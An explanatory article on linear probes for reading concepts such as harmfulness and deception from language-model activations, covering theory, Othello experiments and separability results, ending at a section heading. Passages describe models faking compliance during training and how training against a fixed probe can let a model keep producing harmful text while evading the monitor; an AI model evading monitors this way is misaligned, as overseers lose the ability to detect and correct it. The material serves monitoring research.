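# Can training make safety-relevant concepts linearly readable inside AI models?

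## What it means for a concept to be linearly readable

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers whose meanings are learned in training rather than chosen in advance. A linear probe is a simple tool for finding out what those numbers represent. It multiplies each number in a list by a weight and adds up the results to give a score, such as how likely the text is to be harmful. If the score also works on examples that weren't used to choose the weights, the concept is linearly readable.

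People who oversee AI systems would like harmfulness, deception and similar concepts to be linearly readable. A probe's score takes little computation, since it needs one multiplication for each number in a list the model has already computed. The score also does not depend on what the model says. Most safety training rewards answers that look good, and *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that more capable models may learn to satisfy such training without adopting the intended behaviour, for example by faking compliance during training. Probes for deception have had mixed results in tests, and even a good probe can only detect what the model represents in a simple enough form. This is why there is interest in whether developers can deliberately train models to represent concepts in that form.

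### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that works on one token at a time. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, every layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The paper calls this sum the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible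 next token as a weighted sum of the vector's entries.

An activation, h, is this vector at one layer for one token. Its individual entries need not mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. So there is no particular reason for entry 212 to represent harmfulness. If the model represents harmfulness in a simple form at all, it is more likely to do so along a direction that combines many entries.

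### The linear probe

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), where they wanted to see what each layer of a network contributes. The probe computes

z = w·h + b,

where w is a vector of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Researchers usually fit w and b by logistic regression. They collect activations from labelled examples, turn each score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and charge a loss of −log p on a positive example and −log(1 − p) on a negative one. A computer then searches for the w and b with the lowest average loss. The model's own weights stay as they were.

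Suppose activations have only two entries, with two harmful texts giving (6, 3) and (3, 0) and two benign texts giving (4, 5) and (1, 2). Neither entry alone separates the classes, because the harmful and benign values overlap on both the first entry (6 and 3 against 4 and 1) and the second (3 and 0 against 5 and 2). The difference between the entries does separate them. With w = (1, −1) and b = −1, both harmful texts score 2 and both benign texts score −2, which correspond to probabilities of harm of 88% and 12%. Doubling w and b would change these to 98% and 2% and lower the loss. Scaling them up further would keep lowering it, so researchers add a penalty on the size of w.

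Suppose we then score six new texts. The harmful ones are (5, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 3), with scores of 3, 1 and −2. The benign ones are (3, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 3), with scores of −1, −3 and −4. A cut-off at zero classifies five of the six correctly and misses the harmful text that scores −2. The usual summary measure, the AUROC, does not need a cut-off. It is the probability that a random positive example (here, a harmful text) scores higher than a random negative one. Eight of the nine harmful–benign pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. The exception is the harmful text at −2, which scores below the benign text at −1. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

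A probe needs to be tested on new examples because activations have thousands of entries, and the probe can find accidental patterns in them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested whether a model's activations carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. It split the sentences into five parts, fitted the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, in rotation. It kept all sentences with the same head noun in one part, because otherwise the probe could score well by remembering which nouns were plural. Another safeguard is the control task described in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), in which researchers give each word a random label and fit the same probe to those labels. If the probe learns the random labels about as well as the real ones, its score on the real ones is not evidence about the concept.

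### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode many high-level concepts as directions in activation space, which is why probes should work. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 16 papers that used the phrase by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. They also rightly complain that people mean different things by it.

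Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings of linear representation. The first treats a concept as a direction, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second treats it as something a linear probe can measure. The third treats it as something a researcher can change by adding a vector to the activation, which is called steering. For example, adding the right vector switches the output from English to French without changing anything else. Park and colleagues proved that the three meanings agree under a suitable way of measuring angles between vectors. However, the proof concerns the activation just before the output, and Lee and colleagues object that most probing work is done on middle layers, where the result does not apply.

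Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and argue that a steering vector and a probe's weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of equal length. The two-entry example illustrates this. The step from the average benign activation to the average harmful one is (2, −2), which is parallel to the probe's weights (1, −1). If the units change so that the second entry of every activation doubles, the step becomes (2, −4), and the weights that give the same scores become (1, −0.5). The two vectors are now 37 degrees apart, although the activations contain the same information. A good probe therefore does not automatically provide a good steering vector.

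Researchers also disagree about how much the hypothesis covers. The strong form, that every feature a model uses is a linear direction, is false. Language models place the days of the week on a circle, for instance, which takes two dimensions. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, raise a different problem. If an activation were just the sum of one vector for each concept present, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 would have the same activation, but a network that can reverse sequences must tell them apart. The weak form, that some features are linear directions, can't be refuted by any counterexample. Lee and colleagues prefer claims about one feature in one model, at one layer, on one dataset, with a stated tolerance for error. "Deception is linearly readable" is incomplete because it specifies only the feature.

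### Black or white, mine or yours

Whether a concept is linearly readable can depend on how the feature is defined, as a small model that plays the board game Othello shows. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from random games, only to predict a legal next move. The model never received the board. A non-linear probe, itself a small neural network, could still tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, but linear probes did badly. At the time, this looked like real evidence that the representation was not linear.

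Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", from the standpoint of the player about to move. They fitted the probes on up to 3.5 million games and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Probe and labels | Accuracy at layer 0 | At layer 4 | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
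| Linear, black / white / empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Non-linear, black / white / empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine / yours / empty | 90.9% | 99% | 99.6% |

For comparison, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8% accuracy. A linear probe on an untrained copy of the model gets about 35%, so the information about the board comes from training, not from the probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8% to 99.5%.

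The black-and-white probe fails because a linear score can't capture whether two signs match. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when s and t have the same sign. Suppose the activation holds s and t as two directions, so that any linear score has the form a·s + c·t + b. A disc is black when (s, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and the scores for these two cases add up to 2b. It is white when (s, t) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and those scores also add up to 2b. A working probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second negative, which no choice of a, c and b allows. A non-linear probe can multiply s by t, and Nanda guesses in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the original probe had learned to do this.

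For anyone who wants to monitor a model, a failed probe may only mean that the labels didn't match how the model represents the concept. In that case, a developer can make the concept readable by choosing better labels, without retraining the model. But the better labels were obvious only in hindsight, even in a game with simple rules. It is unclear whether anyone would find the equivalent of "mine or yours" for deception.

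### Present, readable, used, and readable elsewhere

People often conflate these claims. The weakest is that an activation contains the information, which can tell us almost nothing about the model. In Othello, the list of moves already determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could read the moves from the activations and work out the board, and its accuracy would then reflect its own computation. Nanda gives this as a reason to distrust strong probes, and it is why most researchers use linear ones, which can compute very little on their own.

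Linear readability is a stronger claim, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses what the probe reads. Testing that requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the Othello model's activations to flip a disc, then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it, so the model does rely on that direction. Other readable content can have almost no effect. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained models to keep chosen facts readable, then swapped the activations that held them, which hardly changed the models' behaviour.

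A linear probe can also give an overseer information that the model's output does not. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes models that researchers had fine-tuned around a hidden word. In some conditions, a linear probe identified the word almost perfectly although the model's output layer did not rank it highly. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run, on questions about which of two things causes the other. It finds that the model encodes information about the causal direction that its answer does not express.

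Held-out testing only partly shows whether a readout works on new kinds of cases, because the held-out examples normally come from the same source as the fitting data. In the Othello case, Nanda found that a probe for black and white discs, fitted only on moves where black is to play, is almost perfect on those moves, but on moves where white is to play it works reasonably well only after its answer is flipped. Testing only on black's turns would not have revealed this. Similarly, Park and colleagues note that if the French text in the fitting data were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could partly become a probe for men, and it would still score well until it was tested on French text about women.

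### Two ways of training with a probe

In the cases described so far, researchers fit a probe to a fixed model. Developers can also use a probe's score to shape the model. They do this in two quite different ways, and the literature on "training on probes" is confusing unless you distinguish them.

Decodability supervision trains a model to keep a concept readable. Dingeto attaches small linear predictors, called auxiliary heads, to a hidden layer and trains them together with the model on the ordinary language-modelling loss plus w times the heads' loss, where w is a number that sets how much the heads count. The heads are trained to predict true labels, and the concepts they cover are called designated concepts. If y is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one, the head's loss is log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is the logistic loss from before in shorter notation. Training pushes each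 activation in the direction that lowers this loss, which is y times the head's weight vector, so positive and negative examples are pushed in opposite directions.

A probe penalty asks the model to score low. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a positive score marks harmful or dishonest text and the loss for each token is max(0, 1 + z). There is no y in it. Any activation with a score above −1 gets a push against the weight vector, whatever the text really was, and the loss reaches zero once everything scores −1 or lower. (A second term keeps the model close to its starting point.)

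A probe penalty and decodability supervision differ most when a model gives every example the same score. Under a probe penalty, that model's loss can be zero if the score is low enough. Under decodability supervision with equal numbers of positives and negatives, its loss is at least log 2, about 0.69, and the model can only get below that by telling the two classes apart. But if only one example in a hundred is positive, a constant low score already brings the average loss down to about 0.06. Dingeto had this problem with 512 designated words, most of them absent from any given passage. The heads learned to predict "absent" every time, and the loss looked fine, but a refit probe, which researchers fit from scratch on the finished model, found nothing. Giving both classes equal weight fixed it. This is also a good reason to judge every such method by a refit probe and never by the heads.

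The two-entry example shows how a penalty can make a monitor fail. The harmful activations (6, 3) and (3, 0) score 2, so the penalty pushes their scores down. The shortest move to a score of −1 takes them to (4.5, 4.5) and (1.5, 1.5). The benign activations already score −2, so they don't move. The old probe, with its cut-off at zero, now flags nothing. A refit probe could still separate the classes, since the harmful texts score −1 and the benign ones −2, but the gap has shrunk from 4 to 1, and the loss does not prevent it from closing altogether.

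The penalty changes the model's weights rather than moving each point separately, so the score can fall for a good reason or a bad one. The model may stop writing harmful text, or it may keep writing it with activations on the safe side of the line. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the bad outcome when the probe stayed fixed during training, and much better behaviour when the researchers updated the probe after every step. With the updated probes, the concept also stayed about as readable to a refit probe as it had been in the original model. So a probe penalty doesn't necessarily stop a monitor from working. Updating may help because it uses labels, which came from 750 harmful and 750 benign completions in the harmfulness experiments. The model's own loss still doesn't include y, but the probe used to compute that loss has to keep telling the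 two classes apart.

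## Theory: why next-word training makes some concepts linear

Many concepts become linearly readable in models trained only to predict the next token, with no auxiliary head or penalty. Developers who want to make another concept linearly readable need to know why these concepts already are. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes the broad usefulness of what this training teaches as "incompletely understood". However, the role of the last layer, where the model turns an activation into probabilities, is fairly well understood.

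### From activations to odds

Let h be the last-layer activation for some context, meaning the text so far. The model has an output vector g(y) for every token y and gives each token the score h·g(y). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training minimises cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of next tokens in each context.

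Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the total, so

log [p(y₁) / p(y₀)] = h·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

The left side is the log-odds of the two tokens, and the right side is a linear probe whose weights are the difference between their output vectors. If a concept decides between two tokens, it must be linearly readable in the last layer, because the model can only use it there linearly.

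Suppose activations have two entries and the texts are reviews. Let g(good) − g(bad) = (2, 1) and g(film) − g(book) = (−1, 1). Suppose also that a positive opinion raises the log-odds of "good" over "bad" by 3, whatever the review is about, and does not change the log-odds of "film" over "book". If activations change by (a, b) from a negative context to a positive one, then 2a + b = 3 and −a + b = 0. The only solution is (1, 1), so the change must be the same for films and books.

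| Context | Activation | Log-odds, good over bad | Log-odds, film over book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative book review | (0, −1.5) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Positive book review | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Negative film review | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Positive film review | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The common step depends on the concept having the same effect in every context. If praise for a book also raised the log-odds of "film" by 3, perhaps because good novels get film versions, the step for books would be (0, 3), which is 45 degrees from (1, 1). A probe with weights (2, 1) would still separate positive from negative reviews. Linear readability is therefore a weaker requirement than a single shared direction.

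### Where a shared direction comes from

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain why shared directions are nevertheless common. They start from a simplified account of text in which each concept is either on or off, and every combination of values corresponds to its own token. For example, royal and male gives "king", and royal and female gives "queen". A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the probability of "queen" is the probability of female given royal. The concepts may depend on one another. Each context and each token gets its own vector, without assuming that any particular network produces it, so the argument does not rely on transformers.

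Their simpler argument assumes that the log-odds of "king" over "queen" equal those of "man" over "woman", and stay at the same value, in all contexts that leave gender open. By the formula above, g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) then give the same product with the activation from each of these contexts. The two differences can therefore disagree only in directions in which these activations have no component. The assumption holds when the concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is a strong one for real text. In a history of medieval Europe, for example, the log-odds of "king" over "queen" are higher than those of "man" over "woman". *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a looser version, in which the two differences are parallel, within the directions that affect predictions, exactly when the two log-odds stay proportional across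 all contexts.

The other argument concerns contexts that determine the gender. After a text that fixes it as female, "king" should have zero probability. Softmax can't produce an exact zero, but it gets closer as h·(g(queen) − g(king)) grows, so training keeps increasing it. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the vectors in small steps that lower the loss. If the activations stay fixed, each step adds multiples of the same two activations (one for a female context, one for a male context) to both g(queen) − g(king) and g(woman) − g(man). Both differences grow in the same direction, and their starting values matter less and less. If they begin at (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are at right angles and their cosine is 0. Once training has added (10, 10) to each, they are (11, 10) and (10, 11), and their cosine is 0.995.

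Many other vectors would give an equally low loss, and the fact that gradient descent finds these is an example of its implicit bias. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine tends to 1. They also prove that if the activations are trained too, starting as vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the step between the two contexts lines up with the same direction.

That proof covers only part of real training, with one concept, a simplified loss and two contexts. Two contexts have only one step between them, so the proof can't show whether the step stays the same from one context to another. That consistency is important for monitoring because a probe reads contexts, and the evidence on it comes from simulation.

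### The simulated check and the LLaMA-2 check

In the simulations, Jiang and colleagues generated random networks of three to seven dependent concepts, with conditional probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. They hid some of the values and trained vectors to predict the full combination. With seven concepts, there are 128 possible tokens and 2,187 possible contexts. The average cosine between steps for the same concept was 0.972 to 0.997 for output vectors and 0.971 to 0.985 for context vectors. It was 0.973 to 0.990 between output steps and context steps. Matching odds can't explain this, since the concepts were not independent. Linearity also held when the researchers left out some contexts, used shorter vectors or switched to another training method.

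Variety in the training contexts matters. In a case with three concepts, training on too few kinds of context gave the second concept different directions depending on whether the first was on or off. Training on more kinds of context removed the difference. All of these results come from a setting that contains only on-off concepts and in which every token reveals all of them.

In a real model, LLaMA-2-7B, Jiang and colleagues computed the average step between book passages in one language and passages in another. They compared it with the steps between output vectors of word pairs representing 27 concepts. The French–Spanish step for passages lined up best with related word concepts, as the theory predicts, although the cosines were lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower cosines to the complexity of natural language and to abstract concepts that may need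 more than one dimension. Language is also a very favourable test case, because changing a passage's language changes almost every word that follows.

### What the predictions determine

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that each token reveals every concept. In their account, hidden concepts produce both the context x and the next token. They list every combination of concept values as c₁, c₂ and so on, and prove that

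h(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The list in brackets is what an ideal reader of the context would believe about the concepts, so the activation matches those beliefs up to a linear map. It follows that a linear probe can separate two contexts that differ in one concept.

The result requires several conditions. Differences between output vectors must span the activation space (the diversity condition), which is usually a mild requirement. The context and the next token together must nearly determine the concepts, and swapping one token for another must change the odds of each concept only slightly. For the probe, the context alone must nearly determine the concepts. This is a problem for monitoring, because an overseer most needs a probe when the text doesn't reveal the answer. Liu and colleagues note that a speaker's intent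 may shape a sentence without showing in it.

The matrix A also depends on how much each combination's probability varies with the next token. If a concept is unrelated to both the next token and the other concepts, its terms cancel and it disappears from h.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models, using 27 binary concepts. The step for each concept matched the weights of that concept's probe and mostly did not match those of the probes for other concepts. But they fitted the probes on the same word pairs they used to compute the steps, so some agreement was bound to appear.

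*All or None* examines whether two models with the same predictions must have the same linear structure. Suppose the models give identical probabilities after every text, their activations have the same number of entries, and one of the models meets the diversity condition. Then some invertible matrix M turns the first model's activations into the second's, so that h′(x) = M·h(x). A probe with weights w on the second model gives the score w·h′(x) = (Mᵀw)·h(x), where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. A probe with weights Mᵀw therefore gives the same scores on the first model, so a concept is linearly readable in both models or in neither. Marconato and colleagues extend this to models that don't meet those conditions, but only for the part of the activation that affects the predictions, and the rest can differ in any way.

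The theorem implies that a developer can't make a concept linearly readable in the last layer without changing some predictions, unless the activations have dimensions that don't affect the predictions. But real models never make exactly the same predictions, and the theorem guarantees nothing for models whose predictions nearly match. It also doesn't constrain hidden layers, where two models can differ completely and still produce the same output.

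The theorem doesn't determine which properties are linear in the first place. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested several properties in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They asked each model a question about a text, such as what tense a sentence is in, and recorded the probabilities of the possible answers. They then fitted a linear probe to reproduce those probabilities from the model's activation for the text alone. For tense, the average KL divergence between the probe's probabilities and the model's (zero means they match) was about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. Truthfulness was also largely linear, while the results for language and subjectivity were weaker or depended on the model.

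Llama often failed to recognise subjective statements, and probes on its middle layers could approximately recover its wrong answers. These probes read the model's own judgement. An overseer who obtained a deception probe this way would get the model's judgement of what counts as deception, including its mistakes.

### Middle layers and long training

These theorems apply to the last layer, but probes usually work best well before it. Lee and colleagues cite work by Agarwal, Navani and Barez on six traits, including hallucination, sycophancy and truthfulness, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. The survey lists the cause as an open problem. The softmax argument doesn't explain it, because the layers after the fifteenth are non-linear and could use information in many forms besides linear ones.

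The theorems also describe where training would end up if it continued forever, but real training stops, and stopping may be an advantage. Most long contexts in a training corpus occur only once, so each has a single recorded next token. The established theory of neural collapse predicts that training on such data eventually places all tokens equally far apart, which would erase the relation between "king" and "queen". *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports experiments on three artificial languages in which meaningful structure appeared early, then was replaced by this equal spacing given enough capacity and training time. This does not contradict the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, where the same contexts recur with many different next tokens, but it means that more training won't necessarily make a concept more linear.

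### Deception that shows late or hardly at all

Suppose someone asks a model whether it deleted a file, and it is about to answer "No". It deleted the file in one run but not in another. If the next-token probabilities are the same in both runs, then under the diversity condition the last-layer activations are also the same, so no probe on the last layer at that token could detect the lie. Similarly, in the review example, a concept that shifts neither pair of log-odds must satisfy 2a + b = 0 and −a + b = 0, and the only solution is (0, 0).

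Training puts little pressure on a model to represent a concept that only weakly affects the next word. Suppose "good" and "bad" are equally common and a concept is present half the time. If the concept shifts their log-odds by 3, knowing whether it is present lowers the loss by 0.22 nats when one of these words comes next. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) If the shift is only 0.3, the gain is 0.003 nats, nearly 80 times less. If the concept matters for only one word in a thousand, the average gain per word is a thousand times smaller still.

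Late effects are less of an obstacle, because models also learn features that don't help predict the very next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) identifies two indirect ways this happens. The first is pre-caching, in which training favors early activations that hold information useful for later predictions, because later positions can fetch it through attention. The second is circuit sharing, in which a feature that is useful at one position also tends to appear where it isn't, because the same weights run at every position.

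The researchers tested this on Othello, where some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next. Linear probes could still read these squares, but less well than the squares that mattered, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The researchers also estimated how much each part of the training signal contributed to each feature. The direct signal from the next move had no measurable influence on the irrelevant squares, but both indirect signals had some. The 95% confidence interval for total influence was 12.1 to 19.1 for relevant squares and 4.4 to 10.1 for irrelevant ones.

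In small models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so language models rely on it. But blocking it barely changed how well probes could read simple grammar, which the models learned from the direct signal.

Rofin and colleagues did not study deception, but their results suggest it should be readable when it affects later text. If a lie leads to a cover story or a change of subject, next-token training favors representing the lie early. The growing gap in Othello suggests looking for that representation before the last layers. If a lie never affects the text again, next-token training does not favor representing it, although circuit sharing might still produce a representation.

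A model may also be able to use information without representing it linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a finding by Merullo and colleagues that relations between things often mentioned together, such as countries and their capitals, tend to be linear, while rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives, tend not to be. Earlier work had found nonlinear relations even among those the model had learned well.

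### Giving training a reason

A developer can change the training data so that a concept predicts more of the text. This is the idea behind *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), in which the truth or falsity of one statement helps a model complete the next.

Alternatively, the developer can add a loss that depends on the concept. An auxiliary head works almost like two extra tokens called "harmful" and "benign", with w·h + b as their log-odds. If the classes are balanced, learning the concept can lower the head's loss by up to 0.69 nats. With the head weighted at a tenth of the language-modelling loss, the reduction is up to 0.069 nats, about 25 times the gain from a concept that shifts two words' log-odds by 0.3. The all-or-none theorem is a reason to attach the head to a hidden layer, since a head at the last layer may have to change the model's predictions to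 have any effect.

Whether the resulting direction holds in new contexts is a further matter. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse a small network that sees red and blue circles and squares. They measure α, the cosine between the circle-to-square step for red shapes and the same step for blue ones. If α is 1, shape has a single direction. In a two-layer linear network trained to the end,

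α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ describes the inputs and ν_y the targets, the outputs the network learns to produce. Each is the strength of the part of shape's effect that reverses with colour, divided by the strength of the part that stays the same regardless of colour. If νₓ is 1 and ν_y is 0.25, α is only 0.33. Clean labels for shape have a ν_y of zero, which makes α equal to 1 whatever the inputs, but next-token targets can have a ν_y well above zero.

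A probe fitted on red shapes makes more errors on blue ones when α is lower. If the average scores of blue circles and blue squares are four standard deviations apart at α = 1, the probe's error rate on blue shapes is about 2% at α = 1 and about 25% at α = 0.33.

This is a good argument for training on concept labels, but it is weaker for networks that use the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. Yang and colleagues show that, in a simplified ReLU network, clean labels give an α of 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. With messier inputs, α falls and can approach −1, where a probe fitted on red shapes would give reversed answers for blue ones. A developer who adds a head for deception therefore also needs training examples in which deception affects the inputs in much the same way across different kinds of context.

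## Theory: what kernel and separability results guarantee

If a developer attaches a head for deception and the head learns to fit its labels, that doesn't show that training made deception readable, because a linear score might have fitted those labels anyway. Two classes of points are linearly separable if some weighted sum of their coordinates is above a cut-off for one class and below it for the other, and this is very easy to achieve in spaces as large as a language model's activations.

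### Cover's counting theorem

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear score can reproduce. Suppose there are p points with N coordinates each. There are 2^p ways to label every point positive or negative. Cover assumed that the points are in general position, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). The number of labellings that a plane through the origin can separate is then

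C(p, N) = 2·[B(p − 1, 0) + B(p − 1, 1) + … + B(p − 1, N − 1)],

where B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A probe's constant b works like an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so it raises N by one.

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof of the formula. The proof starts with a separable labelling of p points and adds another point. If a plane that produces the labelling can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise, it extends in only one way. Forcing the plane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(p, N − 1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1), and applying this recurrence repeatedly from a single point leads to the formula.

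For the four corners of a square, with a constant allowed, N is 3 and the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 linearly separable labellings out of 16. The two exceptions give diagonally opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels. Black and white discs in Othello have this pattern.

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to 1,500 labelled texts, using activations with 4,096 entries. The sum in the formula then includes every B(1499, k) and comes to 2^1499, so C is 2^1500, or about 10^451. This is the number of possible labellings, so every labelling is separable. To reproduce any set of labels, the researcher needs a w for which w·h equals the label of each text. That gives 1,500 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns, which always have a solution. Labels from coin flips would be as separable as labels for deception, so a perfect fit to these 1,500 texts proves nothing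 about deception.

With enough texts, most labellings are no longer linearly separable. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) defines capacity as the number of points per dimension at which half of all labellings are separable, and Cover's formula puts it at two. In 4,096 dimensions, that is 8,192 texts. By Orhan's approximation, the separable share falls abruptly around that point, from about 98% with 8,000 texts to about 1% with 8,400.

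Real data may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that the assumption usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures. They divide such data into pieces and prove that capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans. If all 1,500 activations lay in one 300-dimensional subspace, capacity would be 600 texts, and almost no labelling of the 1,500 would be separable. A perfect fit would then be good evidence of structure. But activations that nearly lie in a subspace still vary slightly in other directions, and a probe with very large weights can exploit that variation. A researcher therefore needs to know how widely the probe separates the classes, as well as whether it separates them.

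### Margin, held-out accuracy and control tasks

The margin is the distance from the separating plane to the nearest example. Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, cite a textbook theorem on why it matters. Suppose activations have length at most R, and some plane through the origin separates all cases, including unseen ones, with margin γ. If a researcher fits the widest-margin separator to p random examples, then with 95% confidence its error rate on new cases is at most

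2R/(γ√p) + √(2 ln 40 / p).

The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the bound. With 1,500 examples and a margin of half the activations' length, the bound on the error rate is 17%. If the activations pointed in random directions and had random labels, the widest margin on the fitting data would be only about 2% of their length, and the bound would be above 200%, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. So random labels are separable, but the margin is too small to support any prediction about new cases.

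Researchers more often check held-out accuracy. If each text is labelled by its own coin flip, a probe will get about 50% on new texts however well it fits the old ones. But held-out accuracy can mislead when the same material appears in both the training and held-out texts, as the repeated nouns would have in the test of grammatical number. If the 1,500 texts were 15 variants of each of 100 scenarios, and the researcher split them at random, a probe could score well on the held-out variants just by recognising the scenarios.

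A control task can measure how much a probe could achieve just by recognising scenarios. The researcher flips a coin once for each scenario and gives all its variants the resulting label. Suppose the probe for deception gets 95% on held-out variants. If a probe for the coin-flip labels gets 90%, recognising scenarios could explain most of the deception result, but if it gets 55%, recognising scenarios can't explain much of it. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites Hewitt and Liang (2019) for the general warning that a probe's capacity makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

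A control task doesn't rule out every wrong explanation. If the deceptive texts are all longer than the honest ones, a probe that detects only length will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, just as a deception probe would.

### Kernels and the XOR problem

Labelling two signs by whether they match, as with the Othello discs, is a version of the XOR ("exclusive or") problem. Let the inputs again be s and t, each +1 or −1, with a positive label when they match. If we add their product, st, to the input as a third entry, a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) separates the classes with a margin of 1.

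The function φ that turns (s, t) into (s, t, s·t) is a feature map. A kernel gives the similarity of two inputs as the inner product of their features, K(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′), and can often be calculated without writing out the features. For example, squaring the ordinary inner product of two inputs gives the inner product of their features (s², √2·s·t, t²). For any two of the four corners, this squared kernel is 4 if their labels match and 0 if they differ.

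A kernel machine makes predictions by comparing a new input with every training example and adding up these similarities, each multiplied by a fixed weight (Courtois, Morel and Arias, 2022, *Can neural networks extrapolate?*). In the XOR case, let the weight for each corner be its label divided by 8. The score for (1, 1) is then (4 + 4)/8 = 1, and the score for (1, −1) is −(4 + 4)/8 = −1, so the machine classifies all four corners correctly.

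Cover's theorem also applies after a feature map, with N as the number of features. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) uses it this way. Adding non-linear features therefore tends to make every labelling easier to separate, including meaningless ones.

In a neural network, these features have to come from the non-linear steps. Wei and colleagues consider layers that multiply an activation by a matrix M and add a constant c without losing information. Any linear probe on the output is also a linear probe on the input, since w·(Mh + c) = (Mᵀw)·h + w·c, and the reverse holds too. Such a layer can't change whether two classes are linearly separable, so it can only affect separability through a later non-linear function such as ReLU, which may improve the separation or undo it.

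Wei and colleagues measure the change with a score that suits monitoring. They take the smallest number of false alarms a probe can raise while catching every positive, divide it by the number of positives and subtract the result from 1. In 18,360 controlled trials that started from a score of 0.6, they could guarantee an improvement in 5,841 cases that were still not fully separable, using only the points before the non-linear function. The result is unusual because it covers partial progress, which is typical of real probes.

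### Separation by random layers

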